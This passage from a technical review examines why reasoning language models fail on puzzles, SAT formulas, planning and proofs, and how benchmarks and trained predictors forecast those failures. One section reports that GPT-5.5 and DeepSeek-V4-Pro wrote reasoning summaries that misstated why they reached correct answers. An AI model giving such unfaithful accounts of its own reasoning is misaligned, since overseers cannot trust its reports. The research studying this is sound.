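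The reasoning models at first wrote more as puzzles grew. Near the size where their accuracy reached zero, they began to write less, although most were well below the token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A solver's work doesn't fall this way as instances get harder. A short trace can therefore mean either that the puzzle was easy or that the model stopped early on a hard one.

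Long traces are also ambiguous, because on small puzzles Claude often wrote down a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. To exclude this extra text, *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines difficulty as the length of the shortest opening part of a trace that is enough for the model to answer correctly. This measure works less well for verdicts on formulas, since a biased guess can be right without any reasoning.

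### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the tests. One objection concerned length. At about ten tokens per move, the full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi takes

10 · (2^n − 1) tokens,

or about 41,000 for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. But most models failed at around eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that they failed well before the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short anyway. One model stopped with the explanation that it wanted "to avoid making this too long".

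Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require. If the model had just stopped too soon, the moves it did list would all have been correct.

Lawsen's other objection was clearly right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the original tests included such puzzles and scored every attempt as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those sizes. They point out that the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, a size that does have a solution.

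Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts per setting. They asked the model for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long. It still had trouble at around eight disks, so output limits can't be the whole explanation.

Among solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It did worst, and used the most tokens, on those with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. With room for four, one pair can take the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but no trial and error. With five pairs and room for three, few sequences of crossings avoid a forbidden group. Gemini therefore struggled more when solutions were scarce than when they were long, as the search explanation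 predicts. This evidence covers only one model and a few settings.

### Long solutions that need no search

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves but no search, because a short rule gives every move. Odd-numbered moves shift the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction and wrapping around at the end. The direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. Each even-numbered move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is. A long solution therefore doesn't necessarily require search.

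The models seem able to produce the method. Lawsen asked four of them for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always answered correctly in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. Their failures to list every move correctly must therefore come largely from carrying out the method.

However, a fixed chance of error per move doesn't explain the failures well. If one move in 50 went wrong, the first error would come near move 50 on average, and a model would solve five disks (31 moves) only about 53% of the time, but Claude solved five disks almost every time. It also sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. Larger stacks must make individual moves less reliable, perhaps because the model has more disks to keep track of.

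Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution procedure in the prompt, and accuracy did not improve. They conclude that models struggle even to carry out steps they are given. For the Tower of Hanoi, this fits Lawsen's result. For Checker Jumping, the inference is weaker, because the procedure tries each legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had to search.

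Newer models also fail on long tasks that require no search. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) gave eight models sets of facts and rules and asked whether a statement followed from them. Only one rule could prove any given conclusion, so there were no alternatives to try. Half the statements were provable. GPT-5.5, the best model, was right 67% of the time when the proof was 20 rules deep, and most models were close to guessing beyond depth 10. An ordinary Prolog interpreter, which runs such facts and rules as a program, solved even the largest problems in half a second.

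Prompts were longer for deeper proofs, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues also asked questions of different depths about the same programs. The table shows the average accuracy of four models.

| Proof depth | Prompt grows with depth | Prompt fixed at about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 86% |
| 4 | 98% | 77% |
| 10 | 70% | 68% |

Prompt length and depth each lowered accuracy, even when the problems required no search. As depth increased, the Qwen3.5 models' traces kept getting longer, while the other models' traces levelled off. A plateau would eventually cause failures if the token bounds that Tomlinson and colleagues proved for following connections apply to these models.

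### When length follows solver effort

In ZebraLogic, o1-preview's hidden token count stopped rising at about 30 conflicts. In *SMTrap*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sorted Sudoku and zebra puzzles into 12 bands, from 0 to 1,200 conflicts in the solver Z3, and gave 30 puzzles from each band to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Outputs got longer as conflicts increased, though not at every step. Conflicts predicted length better than two other measures of solver effort, decisions and propagations.

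DeepSeek's traces also contained more trial assignments, contradictions and revisions on puzzles with more conflicts. Solver-like search would produce this pattern, but longer traces also tend to contain more of everything. The comparison covers output length, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that the extra conflicts caused mistakes.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, found that such a link can depend on the training data. They used A*, which finds a shortest path through a grid by exploring cells in order of g + h, where g is the distance travelled so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. They generated 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, all with Wilson's algorithm, and recorded every step A* took on each. They then trained a transformer from scratch to write out this record, followed by the path. The number of A* steps exactly measures how hard a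 maze is for the method the model learned to imitate.

On new mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its traces were roughly as long as those of A*. This correlation in length disappeared on Searchformer-style mazes, which have walls scattered at random, and on Drunkard mazes, in which a random walk carves out the open cells. On grids with no walls, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems, and some of its traces reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

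Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends more on how close a problem is to the training data than on its complexity. Their experiment shows that this can happen, but the model was small and saw only one kind of maze in training. It also learned by copying traces, as Pan and colleagues' models did, so the result may not carry over to R1. The conclusion might still help explain why trace length rose and fell with conflicts for Yang and colleagues but not for Verma, since Sudoku and zebra puzzles are common on the web and parity formulas are not.

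### Edges that the prompt never contained

In the graph-colouring results described earlier, o1-mini and R1 failed more often on graphs where a greedy program gets stuck, but those graphs also tended to have more edges. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, repeated the comparison with the number of edges fixed at 19 or 20, and both models tended to make fewer errors on the graphs that were harder to colour greedily. Heyman and Zylberberg can't explain the reversal, but they no longer think the original correlation reflects a cause.

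Instead, the traces showed that models sometimes relied on an edge that was not in the prompt. Suppose a graph has three vertices and two edges, 0–1 and 1–2. Two colours are enough, since vertices 0 and 2 can share a colour. A model that adds an edge between 0 and 2 gets a triangle and wrongly concludes that two colours are not enough.

Heyman and Zylberberg tested six models, some at several effort settings, on 500 graphs with eight vertices and four colours. Most errors were claims that a colourable graph could not be coloured. For each such error, they checked whether the trace or explanation included invented edges, and whether the answer would have been right if those edges had existed. The table gives examples from the high and low ends of the range.

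| Model | Wording | Wrong "impossible" answers | Right if the invented edges existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | friends and shirts | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | mathematical | 39 | 33 (85%) |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | mathematical | 143 | 17 (12%) |

The cause clearly varies between models, though the search may have missed some invented edges. On larger graphs with 12 vertices and six colours, invented edges accounted for 9 of 24 such errors that Grok 3 Mini made at high effort in the mathematical version.

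The models most often invented edges between the highest-numbered vertices, especially 6 and 7. Heyman and Zylberberg used this to test whether the invented edges caused the errors. They generated 400 colourable graphs that lacked the edge 6–7 and would become uncolourable if it were added. Almost every model made more errors on these than on 400 other colourable graphs with the same numbers of edges. This test uses only the final answers, so it doesn't depend on the traces accurately describing how the models reached them.

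When a reasoning model invents an edge that is not in the graph, it makes an error of reading or memory that a correctly working solver cannot make. The solver stores the edges once and looks them up exactly, and any clause it learns follows from the ones it was given. A transformer has to recover the edges from the prompt through attention each time it needs them, so it can fail this way even on a graph that causes the solver no conflicts.

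Misreading could also create a misleading link between solver hardness and errors. If a model adds a false edge to a graph, it is more likely to rule out every valid colouring when the graph has few of them. Similarly, an invented clause is more likely to rule out every solution of a 3-SAT formula near the phase transition, where most variables may already be fixed. A model's accuracy on satisfiable formulas could therefore dip near the transition even if it searched perfectly and misread clauses at the same rate everywhere.

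The Prolog traces contain the opposite mistake. At depth 22, GPT-5.5's summaries of its failed proofs typically started correctly but then described a necessary fact as missing when it was in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made this mistake on 97 of 100 provable statements.

### Traces on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas

Sourav and Balwani looked for signs of failure in how whole traces develop. A program labelled each sentence by its role, such as proposing an assignment, checking clauses or backtracking. They tested five models on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas and, where possible, chose difficulty levels at which each model succeeded only some of the time.

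Llama 3 70B was right on 53% of the satisfiable formulas but only 16% of the unsatisfiable ones, mostly because 80% of its completed answers were wrong "satisfiable" verdicts. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 13B often made the same mistake, while two Qwen3 models were right on nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas.

In the wrong traces, the models wrote less text looking for contradictions and more checking candidate assignments. Sourav and Balwani measured the difference with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random wrong trace above a random correct one, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC was about 0.80 for both Llama models and 0.91 for OLMo after they removed features that describe the answer. It fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 when they used only the sentences before the answer, which is too low to give a useful warning while the model is still writing.

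On the same satisfiable formulas, wrong traces by Llama 3 8B were about half as long as correct traces by Qwen3 14B, and more repetitive. Sourav and Balwani call this "premature verification collapse", but much of the difference may reflect how the two models write. Llama 3 8B's wrong traces were longer than correct traces by Llama 3 70B, at about 3,550 characters against 2,280. When OLMo got the same formula right on one attempt and wrong on another, the wrong trace generally contained less checking.

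Backtracking was more consistent. Sourav and Balwani compared correct and wrong traces from the same model on the same formula, and in all three models compared this way, the wrong traces contained more backtracking. For Llama 3 8B, 3.9% of sentences in wrong traces were backtracking, against 2.1% in correct ones. Solver hardness can't explain this difference, because the formula was the same. Extra backtracking may just mean that an attempt has gone badly.

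### Written steps and the computation behind them

A model can reach an answer one way and write a plausible justification that describes another. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable Prolog statements, but its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact in only 34 of these cases. In 21 others, the summaries incorrectly listed provable facts as missing, and the rest gave a vague reason or none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's traces identified the missing fact in only 11% of its 91 correct rejections. GPT-5.5 did most of the grading of these explanations, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked a tenth of it by hand.

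*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) notes that a longer output may come from the same process running for longer or from a different one, so length doesn't reveal the underlying process either. The paper compares the internal states of reasoning and ordinary models as they write. After adjusting for length, it found that the two kinds of model differed in how their states changed with problem difficulty, most clearly on competitive programming and less clearly on maths and SAT.

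Traces are therefore most useful as a source of explanations that researchers can test by changing the problem, as Heyman and Zylberberg did with the edge 6–7. A similar test for search would use puzzles of the same size, with the same number of clues but very different conflict counts, and check whether wrong answers increase along with abandoned attempts.

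## Trained predictors that use problem structure

A solver's running time depends on many features, so SATzilla combines them in a statistical model. Most of the evidence on language models so far comes from testing one measure at a time, such as conflicts or proof length. A trained predictor can combine dozens of measurements and learn from a model's past results which ones are associated with wrong answers. The closest counterpart to SATzilla for language models is CIRCE, which Hong and colleagues introduced in October 2026.

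### From a word problem to a graph

SATzilla starts from a formula whose variables and clauses are already explicit. CIRCE has to recover them from ordinary text. One test problem is to find the cost of 850 kilograms of coal, delivered in 50-kilogram bags that cost 18 dollars each. A cheap language model, Qwen3.8-27B, writes down the variables, the constraints and the question in a fixed format, without solving anything:

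W = 850, 50B = W, C = 18B, find C,

where W is the total weight, B the number of bags and C the cost. An ordinary program then compiles this description into a graph. Each variable becomes a point, and so does each constraint and the question. A line joins a constraint to every variable it mentions. In simplified form, the coal problem gives seven points and six lines, with no loops.

The graph is more reliable if a program builds it. When Hong and colleagues asked the language model to produce the graph directly, 68% of the graphs for one kind of puzzle were correct, compared with 92.5% for the two-step method.

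CIRCE then summarises the graph in one of two ways. The simpler is a list of 41 features, including the numbers of points and lines, the number of connections per variable, the number of independent loops, and the average distance from the question to the constraints. Sixteen of the features count symbols such as "not", "or" and "=".

The alternative is a graph neural network. It gives each point a list of 64 numbers based on the point's type, then updates every list six times using the lists of neighbouring points. Totals and averages of the final lists describe the whole graph. One version keeps its random starting weights. Hong and colleagues pretrained another version on 5,200 separate problems by hiding parts of each graph and training the network to fill them in. Neither version uses information about which problems language models solve.

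Hong and colleagues feed either summary into a set of small decision trees, which output the probability of a correct answer. They fit the trees separately for each language model and each benchmark.

### How to score a probability

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how well predicted probabilities match what happened:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)],

where yᵢ is the share of correct answers to problem i, p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability, and the logarithms are natural. Lower is better. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly nine times out of ten and another twice out of ten.

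| Prediction | First problem | Second problem | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average for both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.688 |
| A useful predictor | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.444 |
| The exact success rates | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.413 |

Even the exact rates don't bring the score to zero, because individual answers still vary. Overconfident errors raise the score sharply. Predicting 0.99 for a problem that the model always gets wrong adds 4.6 to the sum, while predicting 0.5 adds 0.69.

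AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer comes from a problem with a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong answer, with ties counting half. The example has 11 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, which make 99 pairs. The useful predictor orders 72 pairs correctly and 2 incorrectly. The other 25 are ties because both answers are to the same problem. Its AUROC is therefore (72 + 12.5)/99, or about 0.85. Predicting the exact success rates would score no higher, so even a perfect predictor can have an AUROC below 1.

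### A modest improvement

Hong and colleagues took 200 problems from each of seven benchmarks, which cover SAT story puzzles, logical arguments, small optimisation problems, paths that visit every point of a graph once, zebra puzzles, school mathematics and ordering puzzles. Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each answered every problem ten times. In five-fold cross-validation, each predictor learned from about 160 problems and made predictions for the other 40.

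The table gives averages over all 28 combinations of model and benchmark. The constant predictor always predicts the average success rate in its training data.

| Predictor | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.481 | 0.450 |
| Model's own stated confidence | 0.466 | 0.591 |
| ADeLe (rated demands) | 0.484 | 0.691 |
| PredictaBoard (text embeddings) | 0.465 | 0.607 |
| CIRCE, 41 features | 0.431 | 0.703 |
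| CIRCE, random network | 0.423 | 0.727 |
| CIRCE, pretrained network | 0.421 | 0.730 |

The constant predictor's AUROC is below 0.5 because of cross-validation. If the 40 test problems happen to be easy, the 160 training problems are harder than average, so the constant is slightly too low for easy test groups and slightly too high for hard ones.

Compared with this baseline, the best rival lowers NLL by about 3%, the 41 features by 10% and the pretrained network by 12.5%. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the actual outcome rises from 62% for the constant to 66% for the pretrained network. CIRCE predicts better than its rivals, but most of the uncertainty about individual answers remains.

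The results on SATBench, the SAT story puzzles, matter most for the comparison with solvers.

| Model | Accuracy | NLL, constant | NLL, 41 features | NLL, pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.0% | 0.504 | 0.414 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96.3% | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.161 |
| Inkling | 98.4% | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92.3% | 0.274 | 0.259 | 0.259 |

Problem structure substantially improved predictions only for Qwen3.5-9B, which ran with its reasoning switched off. The other three models made few mistakes, so the predictors had few failures to train on. Even the gain for Qwen3.5-9B may not reflect difficulty. Earlier models did worse on SATBench's unsatisfiable puzzles than on its satisfiable ones, so a predictor could do well just by recognising which puzzles are probably unsatisfiable.

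Hong and colleagues also turned reasoning off or down on the easier benchmarks, to keep accuracy from nearing 100%. For the three larger models, the pretrained network cut the constant predictor's NLL by 8% on the three benchmarks with normal reasoning and by 15% on the two without reasoning. The two groups contain different benchmarks, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. On the school mathematics problems, all the models except GPT-6 Luna had a limit of 128 output tokens, so longer solutions may have failed just because of their length.

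### Two puzzles that differ in one feature

The two golfer puzzles from the opening section show what the network adds to the 41 features. Both have the same clues: Amy finished last, Ana third-to-last and Eve third, while Eli finished above Dan, Dan above Ada, and Ada above Mel. The free places are first, second, fourth and sixth, so Eli, Dan, Ada and Mel must fill them in that order. Forty of the 41 features have the same value for both puzzles.

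| | Who came last? | Who came second-to-last? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers by Qwen3.5-9B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Prediction from 41 features | 0.366 | 0.503 |
| Prediction from pretrained network | 0.804 | 0.282 |

The features rank the puzzles in the wrong order. In the graph of the first puzzle, the point for last place connects to both the question and the clue about Amy. In the second, no clue connects directly to the place the question is about. The network passes information between neighbouring points, so it can detect this difference, which simple counts mostly don't capture.

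The two puzzles have the same clues, so a solver that works out the complete finishing order does the same work for both. Solver effort therefore can't explain why the model always solved one and never the other. Hong and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so the pair doesn't show how often such differences matter.

### Rated demands and text embeddings

The predictors that compete with CIRCE describe a problem without extracting its constraints. One of them, ADeLe, describes what the problem demands of whoever solves it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines scales for 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and the volume of material. A language model rates each problem on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer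 is to guess.

A random forest used these 19 numbers to predict the results of 15 language models on 16,108 problems. The table gives its AUROC for two of the models and the accuracy-weighted average for all 15.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems from familiar tasks | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| New benchmarks | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

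The rated demands transferred much better than text embeddings, which fell from 0.81 on familiar tasks to 0.48 on new benchmarks. But the drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models such as o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to gaps in the training data, including too few problems hard enough to challenge the best models.

Microsoft's announcement of the method, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed on new tasks. This figure may be an AUROC, since the AUROCs for predictions about these two models on familiar tasks were 0.88 and 0.87. Always predicting that GPT-4o would succeed would be right about 71% of the time, so a true accuracy of 88% would be less impressive than it sounds.

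ADeLe's average AUROC was only 0.69 in the comparison with CIRCE, where it had far fewer training problems and a harder test. Zhou and colleagues pooled 63 tasks, so a predictor could score better by recognising that a problem came from an easy task. Hong and colleagues scored each benchmark separately, which removes most of that advantage. ADeLe's NLL was slightly worse than the constant predictor's even though it ranked problems fairly well, so its probabilities must have been poorly calibrated. Its random forest also used fixed settings, unlike CIRCE's trees. AUROC is therefore the more informative comparison, and the 41 features led by only 0.012 on it.

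*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 language models with three kinds of predictor and four kinds of text embedding, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text so that similar texts have similar lists. Most of the 492 combinations were close to chance, and a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. Prediction was weaker still when predictors trained on one benchmark were tested on another.

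Pacchiardi and colleagues also used a more practical measure, the share of questions a user can accept while keeping the error rate among them below a chosen limit. The best combinations did well with a limit of 20%, but the share dropped drastically at 10%. A predictor that ranks problems slightly better than chance is little help to someone who can tolerate few errors.

Asking the model how likely it is to succeed was also unreliable. Qwen3.8-27B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 on the optimisation problems, about as good as CIRCE's, but 0.50 on school mathematics, which is no better than guessing.

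### Predicting failure from a model's hidden state

A language model computes large lists of numbers, called its hidden state, as it reads a prompt. A probe is a small predictor that uses these numbers, so it can work before the model has written anything. *The LLM Already Knows* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe to estimate how good the model's answer would be. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe separated easy from hard questions with an AUROC of 0.94 on one general benchmark and 0.93 on a science benchmark.

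The same method did badly in the comparison with CIRCE. On Qwen3.5-9B, the only model Hong and colleagues could run locally, its average AUROC was 0.54, and its NLL of 0.613 was worse than the constant predictor's 0.570. They suspect that 160 training problems were too few, since Zhu and colleagues used thousands. The method also learned from only one answer per problem, while the other trained predictors used all ten. The comparison is a fair test of what works with little data, but it doesn't measure how much information hidden states contain.

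*LLMs Encode Their Failures* gives better evidence on that and includes a baseline that uses only the length of the question. The table shows AUROCs for GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics at three levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy is measured on the most common of five answers.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
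| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

The probes beat question length at every effort level, so hidden states contain information about success that length does not. The linear probe and question length both became less useful with more reasoning, plausibly because success then depends more on what happens during the reasoning, which no predictor can observe in advance. The nonlinear probe's performance recovered at high effort, but not on the related task of predicting success rates, where its rank correlation with the actual rates was only 0.11.

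Models' hidden states track how difficult a problem is for humans more closely than how difficult it is for language models. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models. The best reached a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings based on students' results in a mathematics competition, but only 0.58 with ratings based on language models' results on school mathematics. The two sets of ratings covered different problems, so this comparison alone is not conclusive. However, when they trained one model further with reinforcement learning, the probe for human difficulty improved and the probe for language-model difficulty got worse.

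*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses human ratings, and traces the difficulty signal to particular attention heads. A probe of this kind could predict how hard a problem looks to people but be of little use for predicting whether the model will fail.

Hidden states can also carry information useful for choosing a solver. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, gave five language models instances of four optimisation problems. When asked, the models often could not state features of an instance, especially those that required calculation. Yet predictors using their hidden states chose a suitable algorithm for each instance about as well as predictors using handcrafted features. The study did not use hidden states to predict the models' own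 mistakes, so a model might encode what makes an instance hard for an algorithm even if this does not affect its answers.

### Planning problems with the names changed

CIRCE's graphs leave out most of the wording, and wording can matter a great deal. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, separated wording from structure in planning, where the task is to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Their seven domains included block stacking (Blocksworld), and they measured difficulty by the length of the shortest plan.

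The action and property names in 40 Blocksworld problems were replaced with meaningless tokens. The rules and the shortest plans stayed the same, so the structure did not change.

| Names replaced | Valid plans by Qwen 2.5-72B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

A predictor that used only structure would give the same forecast in every row. The exact size of the drop is uncertain with 40 problems, and the effect probably depends on the model. In a separate test, Qwen 2.5-14B solved 40% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and none from a version with meaningless names. The larger Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of the ordinary problems and 35% of the renamed ones.

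Debnath and colleagues also tested how well structural measures transfer to new domains. The best was a planning heuristic that adds up the number of rounds of actions needed to reach each unmet goal, assuming that actions never undo anything. In three test domains, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the shortest plan length, compared with 0.66 for the number of objects (a simple measure of size) and 0.40 for a purpose-built neural predictor called ARC.

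This is a strong cross-domain result, but plan length describes the problem rather than the model's failures. The result also covers only problems that a limited search could solve, with plans of at most 12 steps.

Only one cross-domain test, a routing experiment, used the language model's results. For each problem, a router chose between Qwen 2.5-72B and a symbolic planner that always succeeded. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. "Calibrated" means Debnath and colleagues set the router's threshold using 140 of the model's results from the same domain.

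| Domain | Object count | Object count, calibrated | ARC | ARC, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 64 | 86 | 73 | 99 |
| Logistics | 32 | 77 | 50 | 99 |
| Blocksworld with meaningless names | 64 | 85 | 65 | 100 |

Without calibration, the structural scores poorly predicted which problems the model could handle. The calibrated scores are high, but a router that sent every problem to the planner would score 100%. In Logistics, the language model solved almost nothing, so a score of 99% mostly means that the router rarely chose it. The experiment shows that a threshold from one domain can fail in another, but it doesn't show that ARC predicts individual failures well.

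### Measured against solver prediction

Experience with solvers suggested three tests for a predictor of language-model failures, and CIRCE meets the first reasonably well. Its scores come from problems outside the training data, and each success rate comes from ten answers. Hong and colleagues kept logical arguments about the same story on the same side of each split, and likewise SAT puzzles with the same dimensions. But they treated every ordering puzzle as separate, so the two golfer puzzles could fall on opposite sides. The network also had its largest advantage over the 41 features on the ordering puzzles, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.67.

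Hong and colleagues do not report the second test, which would compare CIRCE with a baseline that uses only size. Their 41 features include five for size, but they report no predictor limited to those five or to prompt length. The constant predictor is a much weaker baseline. Size can't explain why the network did better than the features on ordering puzzles, since the features already include it, but it could explain part of CIRCE's lead over the constant predictor. Similarly, the optimisation benchmark mixes four kinds of task, so a predictor could score well there by recognising the task and giving that task's average success rate.

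Hong and colleagues also did not test transfer, so their results are no evidence that what CIRCE learns about GPT-6 Luna would apply to a later model, or that what it learns from SAT puzzles would apply to schedules.

Predictors of solver running time have a much stronger record. For MiniSat on hardware-verification formulas, for example, predictions are typically off by a factor of 1.5. This result can't be converted into CIRCE's because the scales differ, and some of CIRCE's remaining NLL reflects randomness that no predictor could remove. Even so, CIRCE's 12.5% improvement over a constant prediction is a much weaker result than predicting running times within a factor of two.

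The amount of computation is another concern. CIRCE needs a 27-billion-parameter model to describe each problem, even when predicting the failures of a 9-billion-parameter model. As with the slowest solver features, the prediction may not be worth the computation.

### Why structure can help when proof length does not

CIRCE's modest success is compatible with Verma's finding that neither conflicts nor proof length predicted accuracy on small formulas, because none of CIRCE's 41 features measures these or any other kind of solver effort. The features describe the number of constraints, how they connect and where the question fits among them, all of which could affect how much a model has to read, remember and deduce. The golfer puzzles show that such properties can matter even when the solver's work is the same.

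A trained predictor is also more flexible than the solver-hardness hypothesis, which holds that more work for the solver should mean more errors by the model. CIRCE's trees learn the direction of the effect from each model's results. In Verma's experiment, Llama 3.3 made more errors on expanders and Llama 4 made more on ladders. Predictors fitted separately to each model could forecast both patterns from the shape of the graph, although only one pattern matches the order of difficulty for solvers.

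## Benchmarks built on adjustable hardness

Fixed test sets quickly become less useful. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 35% to 95% within three years, and scores on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, rose from 7.0% to 64.6% in eight months. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures to support a benchmark in which one program generates new instances for every test, another checks the answers, and the designer raises the difficulty as models improve.

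An item separates two models only if its difficulty is close to what they can do. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write an item's power to separate the best models as

φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z measures, from 0 to 1, how far models or their developers could prepare for the item. The function φ is largest when θ equals c. As an illustration, suppose a model of ability c solves an item of difficulty θ with probability 1/(1 + e^(θ − c)).

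| Item difficulty | Model with ability 4 | Model with ability 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| 4.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 1.8% |

About 30 items of medium hardness would separate these two models by two standard errors, compared with roughly 760 of the easiest or hardest items.

Esposito and Zhang expect well-placed items to become more and more expensive because they assume experts have to write them. A generator avoids most of that cost, since the designer only has to change a setting. But the setting has to make problems harder for models, not just longer.

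### The NP-problem challenge

Yang and colleagues call their benchmark NPPC and set four requirements for it.

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Complexity | the generator can always produce harder problems |
| Instances | it can produce unlimited new problems at each difficulty |
| Oversight | a program can check any answer quickly, however hard the problem |
| Coverage | the problems resemble many practical tasks |

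NP-complete problems suit the third requirement because their solutions are quick to check. NPPC has 25 of them, and the main tests use 12. The model has to return a solution, so guessing yes or no doesn't help. Each problem has about ten difficulty levels.

| Problem | Level 1 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 5 variables, 5 clauses | 80 variables, 80 clauses |
| Graph colouring with three colours | 5 points, 8 lines | 30 points, 80 lines |
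| Travelling salesperson | 5 cities | 40 cities |
| Bandwidth (number the points so that connected points get close numbers) | 3 points | 8 points |

Ten models, including DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 90 instances at each difficulty level. Nearly all of them scored around 10% or less at the hardest level. On 3-SAT, R1's score dropped later than the other models' scores but still fell to 15% or below.

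The low scores at the top level result partly from how Yang and colleagues set the levels. They first chose the settings by hand, then used models' results to order similar settings and to keep success above 90% at level 1 and below 10% at level 10. They argue that this is not circular, because the models' results do not define what makes a problem hard. That is a reasonable defence of the ordering, but scores below 10% at level 10 provide little evidence about the limits of reasoning, because the level was designed to produce them. The ranking of models is more informative. Across about nine models, NPPC scores correlated at 0.80 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

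The 3-SAT levels also show that a difficulty setting can fail to produce problems that are hard for solvers. Every level has one clause per variable, while the hardest random formulas for solvers have about 4.27. At level 10, a randomly chosen assignment satisfies a random formula with probability (7/8)^80, or about 1 in 44,000, so a program that tried random assignments would usually find a solution within seconds. The difficulty of search therefore can't explain why R1 failed at least 85% of the time. Small errors over a long answer could explain it, since a model that independently satisfied each clause with probability 0.977 would satisfy all 80 only about 15% of the time.

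### BeyondBench and the limits on output

In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 101 models on 44 generated tasks in three suites. On the hard suite, which includes SAT, Sudoku and graph colouring, GPT-5 scored 71.7% and the best open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 59.4%.

The main addition is a length check before each test. A program estimates how many tokens the problem needs and, if the estimate exceeds 85% of the model's limit, cuts the problem's size by a fifth and checks again. A model limited to 32,000 tokens gets Tower of Hanoi puzzles of at most eight disks. This addresses Lawsen's objection that some tests demand answers too long to write. But models with different limits may face problems of different sizes, which makes their scores harder to compare.

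BeyondBench checks answers by listing every valid solution in advance, which works only while the list is short. Its SAT formulas have three to eight variables, so a program can try every assignment (at most 256). NPPC checks only the solution the model proposes, which works at any size.

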